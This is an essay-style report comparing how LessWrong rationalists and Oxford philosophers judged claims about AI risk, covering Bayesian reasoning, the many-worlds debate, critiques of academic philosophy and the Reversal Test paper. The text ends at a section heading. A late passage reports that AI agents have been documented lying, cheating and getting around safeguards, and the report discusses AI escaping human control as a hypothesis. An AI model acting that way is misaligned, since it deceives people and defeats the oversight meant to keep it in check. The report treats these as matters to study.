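# LessWrong rationalism and Oxford philosophy in early effective altruism: two ways of judging claims about AI risk

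## The two groups and how they came to share a movement

Effective altruism is a research field and a community whose members look for the best ways to do good and put them into practice. It took its name in Oxford in 2011, and many of its members came to count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the gravest dangers to humanity. Two groups did much of the thinking behind that judgement. The LessWrong rationalists were bloggers and readers, centred on the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, who hoped to use probability theory and the psychology of bias to reason better. The Oxford philosophers were academics who helped found or shape the movement while working at a university, where careers depend largely on peer-reviewed papers. From the early 2010s, the two groups overlapped enough to form a merged community focused on AI risk.

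### From one institute to a movement

The Future of Humanity Institute came first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 for an initial term of three years, with money from the donor James Martin. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had only three salaried research staff besides the director in the early years. The Institute's first big project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Members talked about the danger from AI, but it did not become a core part of their academic work until about 2010. The Institute closed in April 2024.

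In November 2006 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in the United States, started the group blog Overcoming Bias. Its launch page described the forum as "brought to you by" the Institute, with a disclaimer that neither the Institute nor Oxford endorsed the views on it. Anyone could comment on most posts, but would-be authors first had to send Hanson a thoughtful essay on the blog's topic. An early snapshot of the site, reproduced in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, lists 21 contributors, including Bostrom, Sandberg, the philosophers Guy Kahane and Rebecca Roache, the economist Justin Wolfers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000.

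According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, a few dozen people eventually wrote for the blog, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky, by his own account, posted daily from August 2007 to May 2009, when the site was drawing around a quarter of a million page views a month. He moved his old posts to a new site, LessWrong, as its initial content. Readers know the organised collections of these posts as the Sequences. LessWrong opened in stages in February and March 2009. When the test version went up, Yudkowsky wrote that he had revised some of the plans after talking with "Robin, Nick", presumably Hanson and Bostrom.

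The original About page of LessWrong carried the Institute's name too, but people no longer had to email Hanson to publish, as they had on the older blog. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and a user who had earned 20 points from those votes could publish in the main section without asking anybody. Most readers would not see a comment that had fallen to minus three unless they chose to. Editors still picked which posts went on the front page.

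Effective altruism's own organisations began that same year, initially focused on poverty. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, had resolved to give away a large part of his income, influenced by ethicists such as Peter Singer. In November 2009, he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and a fellow philosopher, William MacAskill. Its members pledge a tenth of their lifetime earnings to effective charities (University of Oxford, 2022). Within a year, 64 people had joined and pledged $21 million between them, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice based on the same principles, followed in 2011, and then the Centre for Effective Altruism was set up as a legal umbrella for the two.

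On 3 December 2011, seventeen people voted on a name for the umbrella organization. MacAskill's paper *The Definition of Effective Altruism* dates the term "effective altruism" to that vote. "Rational" had been another candidate for the adjective. The phrase had already appeared on the rationalist side: a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, titled a page "EffectiveAltruism" in January 2003, and Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" once in 2007. He has since said that the Oxford group chose the term more carefully and that he may not deserve credit for coining it.

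Each group then influenced the other. Sandberg reports that effective altruists adopted several of the Institute's ideas, including existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential). He also reports that the Institute in turn began to choose research topics by asking where its work would make the most difference. In 2014 the two sides set up a joint body, the Global Priorities Project, which the Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA* lists among that year's work.

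### Who belonged where

Yudkowsky and regular contributors such as Scott Alexander, who later ran the blog Slate Star Codex, are the clearest examples of LessWrong rationalists. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill are the clearest examples on the Oxford side. The Institute also hired from computer science, mathematics and economics, so "philosophers" is a slightly loose label for its staff.

Several people don't fit neatly into either group. According to his university page, Hanson has more than ninety academic publications, and he stayed a research associate of the Institute until it closed, yet he also ran the blog from which LessWrong grew. Carl Shulman was on the first list of contributors to Overcoming Bias and returned as a co-blogger in 2012. With Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, he also wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, a formal model of competing AI projects that appeared in an academic journal.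 Yudkowsky spoke at the Institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote a chapter with Bostrom on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge handbook. Any contrast between the groups is therefore one of tendencies, since the same person could write both for a blog and for academic referees, and meet different demands in each.

### Epistemic cultures

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina supplied a term for such sets of demands, "epistemic cultures". She did fieldwork among high-energy physicists at CERN and molecular biologists in Germany, and found that they differed in how they arrived at knowledge as well as in what they studied. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) she defined the term as "cultures that create and warrant knowledge" and, more fully, as the arrangements and mechanisms which, in a given field, "make up how we know what we know". Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and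 Epistemic Cultures*, stress the strong reading of this, that different mechanisms would have produced different knowledge rather than the same knowledge by a different method. They also note that such cultures can converge into new ones after long collaboration.

In this report, an epistemic culture is the set of shared habits by which a group produces, checks and accepts claims to knowledge. The term fits bloggers and philosophers imperfectly, because the physicists and biologists Knorr Cetina studied had instruments that could produce unexpected results, whereas both groups here worked mostly with arguments. But we can still ask who may publish, who looks for mistakes, whether they do so before or after publication, and what happens to a claim after someone has argued successfully against it. In peer review, a few independent specialists, usually anonymous, assess a manuscript before it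 is published, while under open comment any reader may criticize a text afterward.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) apply the concept to people who work on AI risk in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and related ideas have merged into one, with its own forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

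### Bayes' rule

The rationalists' common language was Bayesian probability, which treats a belief as a matter of degree and prescribes how far new evidence should move it. The calculation is simplest in odds. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

The first term on the right is the prior odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Their product is the posterior odds.

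Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. If one person is sick for every nine who are healthy, the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A positive test multiplies the odds by 3, giving posterior odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 3 in 12, or 25%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 100 people, 10 are sick and 9 of them test positive, while 90 are healthy and 27 of them test positive, so 9 of the 36 people who test positive are sick.

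The starting odds matter a great deal. Someone who began at 1 to 99 and accepted the same test would end at 3 to 99, or about 3%. A second positive result would take the first person from 25% to 50%, but only if the second test does not tend to repeat the first one's errors.

This mathematics was familiar at Oxford, where Bostrom had worked on a difficult area of probability theory before the Institute existed. The hard part is finding the numbers. In a clinic, both inputs come from counting patients. When the claim is about machines that nobody has built, the evidence is often just an argument that sounds convincing, and people can produce convincing arguments for false conclusions too. How much such an argument should move a careful reader depends on how often bad arguments survive the same scrutiny. Peer review and open comment are therefore both tests, like the one in the clinic, and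 a reader would want to know how often each passes sound claims and how often it passes unsound ones.

### Why AI risk was a hard case for both

Some of effective altruism's early claims were based on data that a sceptic could check. Ord's paper on cost-effectiveness in global health showed that some health programmes in poor countries did many orders of magnitude more good per dollar than others, so a donor who ignored the difference could easily lose 99% of the possible benefit.

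In 2010 a sceptic about AI risk had nothing comparable to examine. The worry was that machines would one day surpass human intelligence and that people would not be able to control the result. This might happen very quickly if AI systems could improve AI, a hypothesis known as the intelligence explosion. No existing system was close enough to human intelligence for an experiment to test these claims directly, and no established discipline covered the whole question. A philosopher could say whether the conclusion followed from the premises, but several of the premises were about the future of computer science. Sandberg remembers that most mainstream thinkers at the time did not see AI as progressing very fast. He adds that when the Institute began to survey experts on when human-level AI might arrive, the main finding was how little they agreed. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer,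 for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics dismissed the people working on such risks as "very fringe".

This weakened each culture where it was normally strong. Peer review relies on independent specialists, and here there were hardly any. A journal editor could choose between referees who knew the topic because they already took it seriously and referees who had never thought about it. Open comment draws on a wider pool of critics, but LessWrong's regular users were self-selected, and many had learned to reason from the same few hundred posts, so their agreement was closer to one test of a claim than to many independent ones. Neither group could wait for results, because if the claim was true, people had to act on it before anyone could confirm it.

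### What evidence there is

Both groups wrote a good deal about how people should form beliefs. These statements of method are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to read too much into, because people describe the reasoner they would like to be. Written disputes show more of how people actually reasoned, since an opponent forces a writer to show what he or she will accept as an answer. But people who enjoy arguing in public write most of them, and readers who quietly stopped believing something left no record of it.

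The few ideas that exist as both a blog post and a journal article allow something like a controlled comparison. Often the same person, or two close colleagues, wrote both versions, so differences between the texts may reflect the editor's word limit more than cultural differences. The comparison also excludes ideas that never got past a referee or that nobody thought worth submitting.

People who had to reach a verdict, in some cases with money at stake, also assessed AI risk between 2008 and 2016. Their assessments were not fully independent, because the assessors were few and had often read one another's work or met. Later writers reexamined the early arguments with more distance, but by then they knew how the technology had developed, and some of them belonged to the merged community.

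Insiders' histories and outside studies of the movement have different weaknesses. Sandberg warns that his account will be neither unbiased nor complete. Insiders' records disagree even on dates. Giving What We Can dates its own launch to November 2009, while the University of Oxford dates it to December. The Effective Altruism Forum dates the founding of LessWrong to early March 2009, while other accounts put it in February. These differences are small, but they suggest some caution about the same people's memories of who persuaded whom. Outside observers have less at stake, but Ahmed and colleagues studied the community after the two groups had merged, which makes it hard to tell which habits came from the blogs and which from the university.

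Forecasts are the only kind of evidence that can be checked against events. Some of what people in both groups expected of AI has now happened, or failed to happen by the date they gave. But a forecast can be scored only if it has a date and a definite outcome, and the central claim, that advanced AI might one day destroy humanity, usually had neither. A writer who was right about how fast AI would improve may still have been wrong about what it would do.

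## What LessWrong writers said about finding the truth

The fullest account of the rationalists' method is a series of essays that Yudkowsky posted in May 2008 and later included in the Sequences. He wrote them partly to argue against his younger self. In *When Science Can't Help*, he recalls that at eighteen he had a theory that consciousness came from loops in time hidden in quantum gravity, though he admits he has simplified the story. He made sure the theory had a testable prediction, that tiny structures inside neurons would support coherent quantum states. He could have spent ten years on the experiment, got a negative result, admitted his mistake and still counted as a good scientist. Under the rules he had learned, he had no way to know beforehand that he had picked a bad theory to test.

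Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* that Science gives people too much freedom in what they believe. He used "Science", with a capital letter, to mean the ideal that teachers pass on to students, not what happens in laboratories and journals. Under that ideal, people may believe whatever experiments haven't ruled out, as long as they try to test it. Probability theory doesn't allow this. In his example, a positive test at a routine screening raises a woman's chance of having breast cancer from 1% to 7.5%. Her doctor can't round that down to "no" because the test is inconclusive, or up to "yes" because pessimism seems wise.

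Yudkowsky applied the same rule to cases where nobody can look up the starting figures. He argued that someone who doesn't know the prior still has to guess it as well as possible and can't choose one for convenience. A reader objected that we don't live in a maths problem and that data can be bad. This is fair, because any doubt about whether the test works at all should pull the estimate back toward the 1% the woman started with.

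### Many worlds as a test case

Yudkowsky wanted an example on which the two standards gave opposite answers, and he found one in quantum mechanics. Physicists describe a particle by a wave function, which can cover several possible outcomes at once and changes smoothly according to one equation. But anyone who measures the particle sees only one outcome. The Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional textbook account, therefore adds a second rule, that the wave function "collapses" to one result when someone measures the particle.

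In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed what is now called the many-worlds interpretation, which drops the second rule. In this interpretation, the instrument and the person reading it obey the same equation as the particle. The wave function then contains several branches, each with an observer who has seen a different result. The branches quickly stop affecting one another, a process called decoherence, so no observer notices the others.

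The results of every experiment so far are equally probable under the collapse and many-worlds accounts of quantum mechanics, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Someone who thought collapse ten times as likely as many worlds before seeing the data should still think so afterward.

Everything therefore depends on the prior. In *Decoherence is Simple* Yudkowsky took his from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor. Imagine writing each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs its predictions. A program that is n bits long gets a prior probability of 2^−n, so every extra bit halves it. If one program is ten bits shorter than its rival, the prior odds in its favour are

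2^−n / 2^−(n+10) = 2^10 = 1,024

or about 1,000 to 1. With a likelihood ratio of 1, they stay there.

Yudkowsky argued that a theory isn't more complicated for implying many unseen worlds, because he judged complexity by the length of the program that describes a theory, not by the memory the program uses when it runs. The worlds all follow from the equation, so nobody has to list them. Similarly, chemists don't object to atomic theory because a gram of hydrogen contains some six hundred billion trillion atoms, though they would object if it needed that many separate laws. He also pointed out that people once used Occam's razor against the idea that nebulae are distant galaxies, because it added so many stars. In another example, he asked readers to imagine a spaceship that the expansion of the universe has put permanently out of reach. Supposing that the ship has vanished leaves fewer objects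 in the universe but requires an extra rule, and he thought of collapse as an extra rule of the same kind.

I find no weakness in this reply to the complaint about the number of worlds, but it does much less to settle the odds.

Yudkowsky wrote that one could write both theories as programs and count the lines, but he didn't do the count, so ten bits is only an illustration. Ten bits is barely more than one typed character, and switching to a different programming language could easily change a program's length by that much. A fair comparison also requires both programs to produce the same output. Physicists calculate the chance of each result with the Born rule, which the textbook account attaches to collapse. Defenders of many worlds have to derive the rule from the remaining equation, and whether anyone has done so is still disputed.

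Some defenders of the many-worlds theory, such as the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, compare it to Copernican astronomy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputes this comparison in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. He had earlier made a less flattering comparison to libertarianism, because in both cases people start from premises that almost every educated person accepts and reach conclusions that most reject.

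### Science or Bayes

In *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?*, posted on 13 May 2008, Yudkowsky argued that physicists who won't adopt the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics until it makes a new prediction are following the rules of Science rather than being lazy or biased. His readers therefore had to decide whether the scientific ideal itself was wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky also presented the case for requiring experimental tests at length. He wrote that science began as a rebellion against people who thought they could find the truth by reasoning alone. He warned that if elegance were enough to get a theory accepted, somebody would soon add angels to physics because angels are elegant. *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* describes science as more trustworthy than the people in it. Stubborn researchers can win only by making predictions that might fail, so even their stubbornness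 produces knowledge.

He also warned that his own method was far harder to use, since "a single error in a hundred steps can carry you anywhere". If each step has a 99% chance of being sound, and the errors are independent, all hundred are sound only about 37% of the time. A scientist who goes wrong, by contrast, may waste a couple of decades before another experiment corrects the mistake. One reader of *Science Isn't Strict Enough* explained that scientists sort claims into proven, falsified and uncertain, which throws away information but makes errors easy to correct, while someone who tracks exact probabilities keeps both the information and the errors.

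Yudkowsky updated that essay with a comment from a reader, Nick Tarleton, which he thought made the point better than he had. Tarleton saw the problem as "encouraging a private, epistemic standard as lax as the social one". On this reading, journals can keep demanding experiments while individuals hold their own beliefs to a stricter rule. This position is much milder than the title of *The Dilemma* suggests.

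The blogger Topher Hallquist called the LessWrong community "against scientific rationality". He wrote that throwing out the rules of science because an ideal reasoner wouldn't need them is like advocating anarchism because Superman would make the police unnecessary. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, Scott Alexander (2015) replied that he wanted science and some extra tools as well. His example was a well-conducted meta-analysis that supported psychic powers, with a result that chance alone would produce less than once in eight billion tries. Hardly any scientist believes it, because psychic powers were so improbable to begin with. That prior makes people more cautious than the experimental rules require. Hallquist was worried about the opposite case, where someone's prior favours the strange conclusion.

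### From other worlds to future machines

In *When Science Can't Help*, Yudkowsky responded to a reader who had asked why he cared about untestable questions. He answered that scientists rarely get easily tested questions wrong, and that he was concerned with questions that will have enormous consequences later but can't easily be tested now. His main example was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology can revive them. Borrowing a comparison from Mike Li, he wrote that waiting for a successful revival before taking cryonics seriously is like refusing to get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital.

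AI hardly appears in the essay, but it ends with a joke about an experimental result that refutes your theory by wiping out your species. The author had founded an institute to prevent roughly that outcome.

Claims about future AI resemble the many-worlds case. One such claim is that AI systems able to improve AI would escape human control. In 2008 a sceptic could point out that this hadn't happened, but people who believed the claim didn't expect it to have happened yet. Suppose they gave a 1% chance of a clear warning by then, and everyone else gave no chance. The absence of a warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, which would move a person from 50% to about 49.7%. The person's estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the prior and the arguments behind it.

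The most important limit to this resemblance comes from Yudkowsky himself. He chose physics because simplicity has an exact meaning there. In healthcare or economics, he wrote, you may not be able to say formally which hypothesis is simplest, or what the evidence supports. The future of AI is much more like economics. Nobody can write "machines will outgrow human control" as a program and count its bits, so people relied on analogies, such as human evolution or earlier technologies, and different analogies led them to very different priors. When LessWrong reposted the essays for a new round of discussion, a reader asked under *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* how anyone could be sure that the probability calculation wasn't just armchair reasoning again. For many worlds, the exact meaning of simplicity in physics offered at least the beginning of an answer.

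The two interpretations of quantum mechanics may keep making the same predictions for a very long time, but rival hypotheses about AI would start to make different predictions as the machines improved, so a person could make a rough estimate in 2008 and expect to revise it.

### Being right early

If the evidence that convinces a whole profession arrives late, a careful individual may be right before the experts are. Yudkowsky argued that scientists already depend on this. According to the summary in *Faster Than Science*, there are too many possible theories for anyone to find the true one by accident, so somebody must be judging well before the decisive experiment. His model was Einstein, who claimed to know that his theory was right before it was publicly proven. The summary of *Einstein's Speed* adds that this is much harder than finding the truth once the evidence is overwhelming. The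 example is biased, because we remember Einstein for having been right and can less easily name physicists who were just as sure of a false theory.

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky suggested telling a future Einstein from a crank by checking their views on disputes that he considered settled. His examples were atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the rejection of philosophical zombies (imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness). He thought people who got those right would be worth listening to on less settled questions. He recognized some of the method's weaknesses. His three examples had more in common with each other than with, say, dietary science, and a longer list would be more likely to include a mistake.

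A LessWrong critic who had studied quantum theory for years objected to making the many-worlds interpretation a benchmark of rationality at all. Another problem with the benchmark is that if readers decide whom to trust partly by who agrees with Yudkowsky about physics, those people's agreement with him about AI is weaker evidence than it looks.

Hanson raised a related worry in a May 2008 comment on *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*. Yudkowsky had written in that post that people who lose their trust in the sanity of those around them seem able to judge strange ideas on their merits. Hanson instead expected "a high variance response", with some people becoming more rational and others falling deeper into delusion.

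The rationalists did ask for safeguards. One was calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims someone gives an 80% chance should turn out to be true. People can practise this on questions with known answers. Another was betting, which Hanson had long promoted, because people who stand to lose money tend to be more careful about what they claim. The rationalists also told one another to look for evidence against their own ideas. Yudkowsky's *Positive Bias: Look Into the Dark* (2007) uses a classic psychological experiment, the 2-4-6 game. Players learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and may test other triples. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and try only triples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule is that the numbers rise, and players find this out only if they test a triple that their guess forbids.

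These habits had some effect on people's estimates. In a LessWrong survey that Alexander cites, people who had signed up for cryonics gave it only a 12% chance of working, on average. Hanson gave it 6%. Those who signed up thought a small chance of a very long life was worth the price, and the same reasoning could lead someone to fund work on AI risk while thinking disaster unlikely. Alexander still found Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck a lot of the time".

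The safeguards were weakest for questions about AI, where people most needed them. Good calibration on general knowledge may not carry over to questions about machines that don't exist, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. The remaining safeguard was criticism from readers. Yudkowsky told his readers to check what he said about quantum mechanics in a textbook, or to ask a physicist they trusted. He was also reassured that Aaronson, Hanson and several thousand others hadn't told him his physics was wrong. How much their silence counts as evidence depends on how many competent people were reading closely enough to object, and for AI there were few. A former member argued in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* that the Sequences taught people to prefer thought experiments to real ones, and that this was bound to lead to mistakes.

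### The case against academic philosophy

Philosophers mostly lack the experiments that eventually correct scientists, and some LessWrong writers were scathing about philosophy. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute by 2012, criticized the discipline in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011) after, by his account, spending thousands of hours in the literature. He argued that even the clearer philosophers rely on intuitions without knowing how brains produce them. He also thought that too many spend their time reinterpreting dead philosophers, and that too few know any AI, a field where people soon notice a confused idea because nobody can program it.

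Muehlhauser also blamed the journals. He said a philosopher had a better chance of publishing on Gettier problems (puzzles about whether a justified true belief is always knowledge) than on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself. If he was right, the shortage of journal articles about AI risk was poor evidence against the risk. But he gave no figures for submissions or rejections, so it is hard to know whether editors were turning such papers away or nobody was sending them.

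Muehlhauser criticized his own side too. He wished that Yudkowsky's best work were in "standard academic form" instead of spread over hundreds of posts in an idiosyncratic vocabulary. In the comments, a professional philosopher made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky's decision theory. Much of Muehlhauser's advice on writing philosophy was standard academic advice. He told writers to keep the article under twenty pages, use the field's usual terms, cite the literature and revise the draft. But he departed from academic practice by making independent referees optional. Writers were to show their drafts to fellow rationalists and then publish "in a journal or elsewhere".

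The next year he proposed a new syllabus in *Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant*. Judea Pearl developed probabilistic networks that AI researchers use, and Daniel Kahneman studied how human judgement goes wrong. Muehlhauser wanted students to learn logic, probability, computation and the psychology of reasoning before they studied the big questions. His reading list included textbooks on AI and modern physics, and he named Carnegie Mellon University as the nearest model. When a commenter asked how he would win over working philosophers, he said that he couldn't change universities quickly enough to matter and was writing for people outside them. That was probably realistic, but it meant that few of the people he was criticizing would read his arguments and reply.

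By January 2013 he had narrowed his criticism. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*, addressed to the host of a philosophy podcast, he still called about 99% of philosophy "crap", compared with perhaps 88% of physics, but he granted that Hume and Frege had made progress without modern psychology. When a commenter listed the latest articles in a leading philosophy of science journal, several of them about probability, he agreed that this part of the field was useful. He added that his institute meant to borrow ethicists' work on moral uncertainty. He also wrote that Bostrom held a post at Oxford and published in leading journals while taking roughly the same approach as he and Yudkowsky did. He therefore thought the discipline's institutions could accommodate the kind of work he wanted, even though he was its harshest critic on LessWrong.

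### Objections from philosophers and from within

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, had debated Yudkowsky online before he spent about an hour on three of the 2008 posts. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, Pigliucci (2010) pointed out that many philosophers of science think Bayesian reasoning is a good model of what scientists already do, so it is odd to ask anyone to choose between Bayesian reasoning and science. He thought Yudkowsky favoured many worlds for its simplicity or beauty and then claimed the support of Bayes' theorem. He argued that the theorem can't settle the dispute because the data can't move the priors here. He added that simplicity and beauty have often led physicists to the wrong theory.

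The argument about the data doesn't really answer Yudkowsky, who agreed that the data don't change the odds but claimed that the odds were uneven to start with. One of Pigliucci's commenters said that he could invent five rivals to any scientific theory, all with identical predictions, and that they wouldn't all be equally probable. Yudkowsky makes his argument in full in *Decoherence is Simple*, which wasn't among the three posts Pigliucci read. Muehlhauser's complaint that the ideas were scattered over hundreds of posts seems justified here.

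Pigliucci's historical point is harder to answer. Yudkowsky gave his own examples, galaxies and atoms, and noted that statisticians and AI researchers had tested definitions of simplicity by how well they helped programs predict new data. This is a reason to trust simplicity when making predictions. But collapse and many worlds make the same predictions, so past success at prediction can't show that the simpler of the two is true.

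Peter Turney, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of science, agreed with Yudkowsky's general outlook but objected to his picture of science. In a comment on *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*, he wrote that the "Science" Yudkowsky attacked was essentially Karl Popper's account, which later philosophers had criticized and revised at length. Other readers observed that scientists weigh plausibility all the time when deciding what to test. If they are right, Yudkowsky's real disagreement with scientists was about what a community should publicly accept and on what evidence.

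The best argument for the slower standard came from another LessWrong reader, who thought Yudkowsky had paid too little attention to science as a social process. Scientists have to convince sceptical experts who start with different priors. Suppose one expert gives a hypothesis odds of 1 to 1 and another gives it 1 to 1,000. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves the first to 10 to 1 and the second to 1 to 100, so they still disagree. Evidence with a ratio of a million moves the first to a million to 1 and the second to 1,000 to 1, so both now think the hypothesis is almost certainly true. A profession that has to agree therefore needs something closer to the stronger evidence, even if a careful person may reasonably act on the weaker.

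Another commenter used AI risk as an example of how incentives can bias the arguments people hear. The commenter said that someone can make a living by collecting reasons why AI might kill everyone, but gains nothing from finding equally good reasons why it won't, so the arguments in circulation could be a biased sample. Academics had the opposite incentive for as long as their colleagues thought the subject disreputable, so it is worth asking what led people to make the arguments on both sides.

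In 2026 an essayist who was deeply worried about AI defended science's slower standard of evidence, comparing scientists to a court that throws out rumours even when they are good evidence. This standard can delay consensus for decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, some eighty years before there was anything like a consensus. But on the essayist's view, the standard also lets people who will never share a prior agree on a body of facts. The essayist strongly disagreed with sceptics who thought estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide policy, but had some sympathy with them because the essayist expected looser standards of evidence to bring vaccine bans sooner than sensible rules for AI.

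The same writer thought there was a serious chance that these cautious norms would get people killed, because AI was changing faster than researchers could study it. A randomized trial by the evaluation group METR had suggested that AI tools from early 2025 slowed software developers down slightly. When researchers tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, the design failed because developers dropped out or switched tasks to avoid having to work without AI. The writer hoped that the speed of change would also help. Each new model gives researchers something to test, and they have already documented AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, so a scientific consensus on AI risk might form much faster than the one on climate did.

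## How Oxford philosophers worked, and how well peer review performs

Philosophers can settle few of their arguments by experiment, so they rely on one another to find mistakes, preferably before publication. They write papers in a form that makes mistakes easier to find.

### How a philosophy paper is made

A typical paper in analytic philosophy, the dominant style at Oxford and in most English-speaking departments, defends one fairly narrow claim. The author first reviews published work on the topic, so that readers can see what is new and who disagrees. The author then states the premises one by one, so that a critic can reject one without having to guess the others.

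Philosophers often test general principles with imaginary cases. Suppose someone claims that knowledge is justified true belief. A critic might describe a woman looking at a clock that stopped twelve hours ago. She believes it is three o'clock, with good reason, and she is right, but most philosophers wouldn't say that she knows it. One convincing counterexample is enough to refute a definition, so careful authors look for counterexamples themselves, collect more at seminars, and spend much of the paper answering them.

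The author then submits the paper to a single journal. An editor may reject it straight away. Otherwise the editor sends it to specialists, typically two, who usually don't know who wrote it. The author never learns their names. Anonymity lets a junior referee be blunt about a famous professor's work. Even a favourable decision at this stage is usually a request to revise the paper and explain each change.

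### The Reversal Test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) appeared in *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy. Bostrom and Ord asked whether making people more intelligent would have good long-term consequences. They assumed that the method, perhaps genetic engineering, was medically safe and affordable, and they left open whether using it might be wrong for reasons other than its consequences.

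Nobody can calculate the long-term effects of such a change, so people must rely partly on intuition. Bostrom and Ord argued that removing a bias from intuition can sometimes help more than gathering further facts. They suspected that status quo bias affected these intuitions, and defined it as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

Bostrom and Ord drew their evidence from psychology and economics. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered them a swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random assignment should have given roughly half of them the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord didn't rest their case on this result, because the students may just have grown fond of their gifts, which wouldn't be a mistake.

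Bostrom and Ord thought a study of electricity customers in California was harder to explain away. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and researchers asked both to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose the service they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose the service they already had and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Even so, Bostrom and Ord admitted that it is "hard to prove irrationality or bias".

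Bostrom and Ord next turned to the published objections to enhancement. Søren Holm, for example, had doubted that a general rise in intelligence would benefit anyone, because people gain status from being cleverer than others and a general rise would give nobody that advantage. Supporters of enhancement could attribute such views to a bias against new things, but opponents could just as easily accuse them of the opposite bias. Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to decide between the two sides.

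Their test is to reverse the proposal. Someone who thinks that raising intelligence would make the world worse should ask whether lowering it would make the world better. Most people will say no, which commits them to thinking that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few levels are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if human intelligence happened to be at one. People who reject both changes therefore need to explain why it would be. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord conclude, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

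This is really an argument about prior probability, although the paper contains no odds.

Bostrom and Ord then considered reasons their opponents might give for keeping intelligence at its current level. One was that evolution might have set it at the best level, as it presumably did with the size of the heart. They replied that our distant ancestors had no use for algebra and could hardly spare the food a larger brain needs, and that evolution favours having descendants over being happy. Another reason was that change can be too expensive to be worthwhile, which may be why the United States is right not to adopt the metric system. They replied that schools and tax codes would have to adapt to cleverer people only once, while the benefits would last.

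They answered the objection that enhancement is risky by arguing that surprises can be good as well as bad. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music. They also considered the view that we have reason to benefit existing people, but no reason to create people with better lives. They pointed out that even someone who holds this view would think it foolish to make himself less intelligent by eating lead paint.

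Weighing lasting benefits against the costs of change still takes intuition, so the bias could return. They therefore added a thought experiment, the Double Reversal Test. A poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that will permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than people were before the accident. Anyone who opposes adding more poison to prevent this has accepted the same outcome that enhancement would have produced without the accident.

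Bostrom and Ord also gave cases where their test doesn't favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people at their current height. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now, which would mean he passes the test.

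Bostrom and Ord say that if people's considered judgement changes after the test, status quo bias had affected it before. This step looks weaker than the rest of their argument, because someone could change her mind after the story about the water reminded her of a benefit she had overlooked. In a later journal article, another philosopher argued that Bostrom and Ord had missed one way of meeting their challenge and that the test applies to fewer cases than they thought. The critic thanked Ord for comments on earlier drafts.

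Many people also had a chance to object before publication. Bostrom and Ord had presented versions at a seminar in Oxford and at conferences in Oxford, New York and Stockholm. They thanked Sandel, Peter Singer and Robin Hanson for comments, along with two anonymous referees and six anonymous members of the journal's editorial board. Four months after the paper appeared, Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog that its subject would have suited well. A blogger could have explained the central idea in a page, but Bostrom and Ord took 24 pages and used many of them for evidence and replies to objections.

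### The Future of Humanity Institute and its faculty

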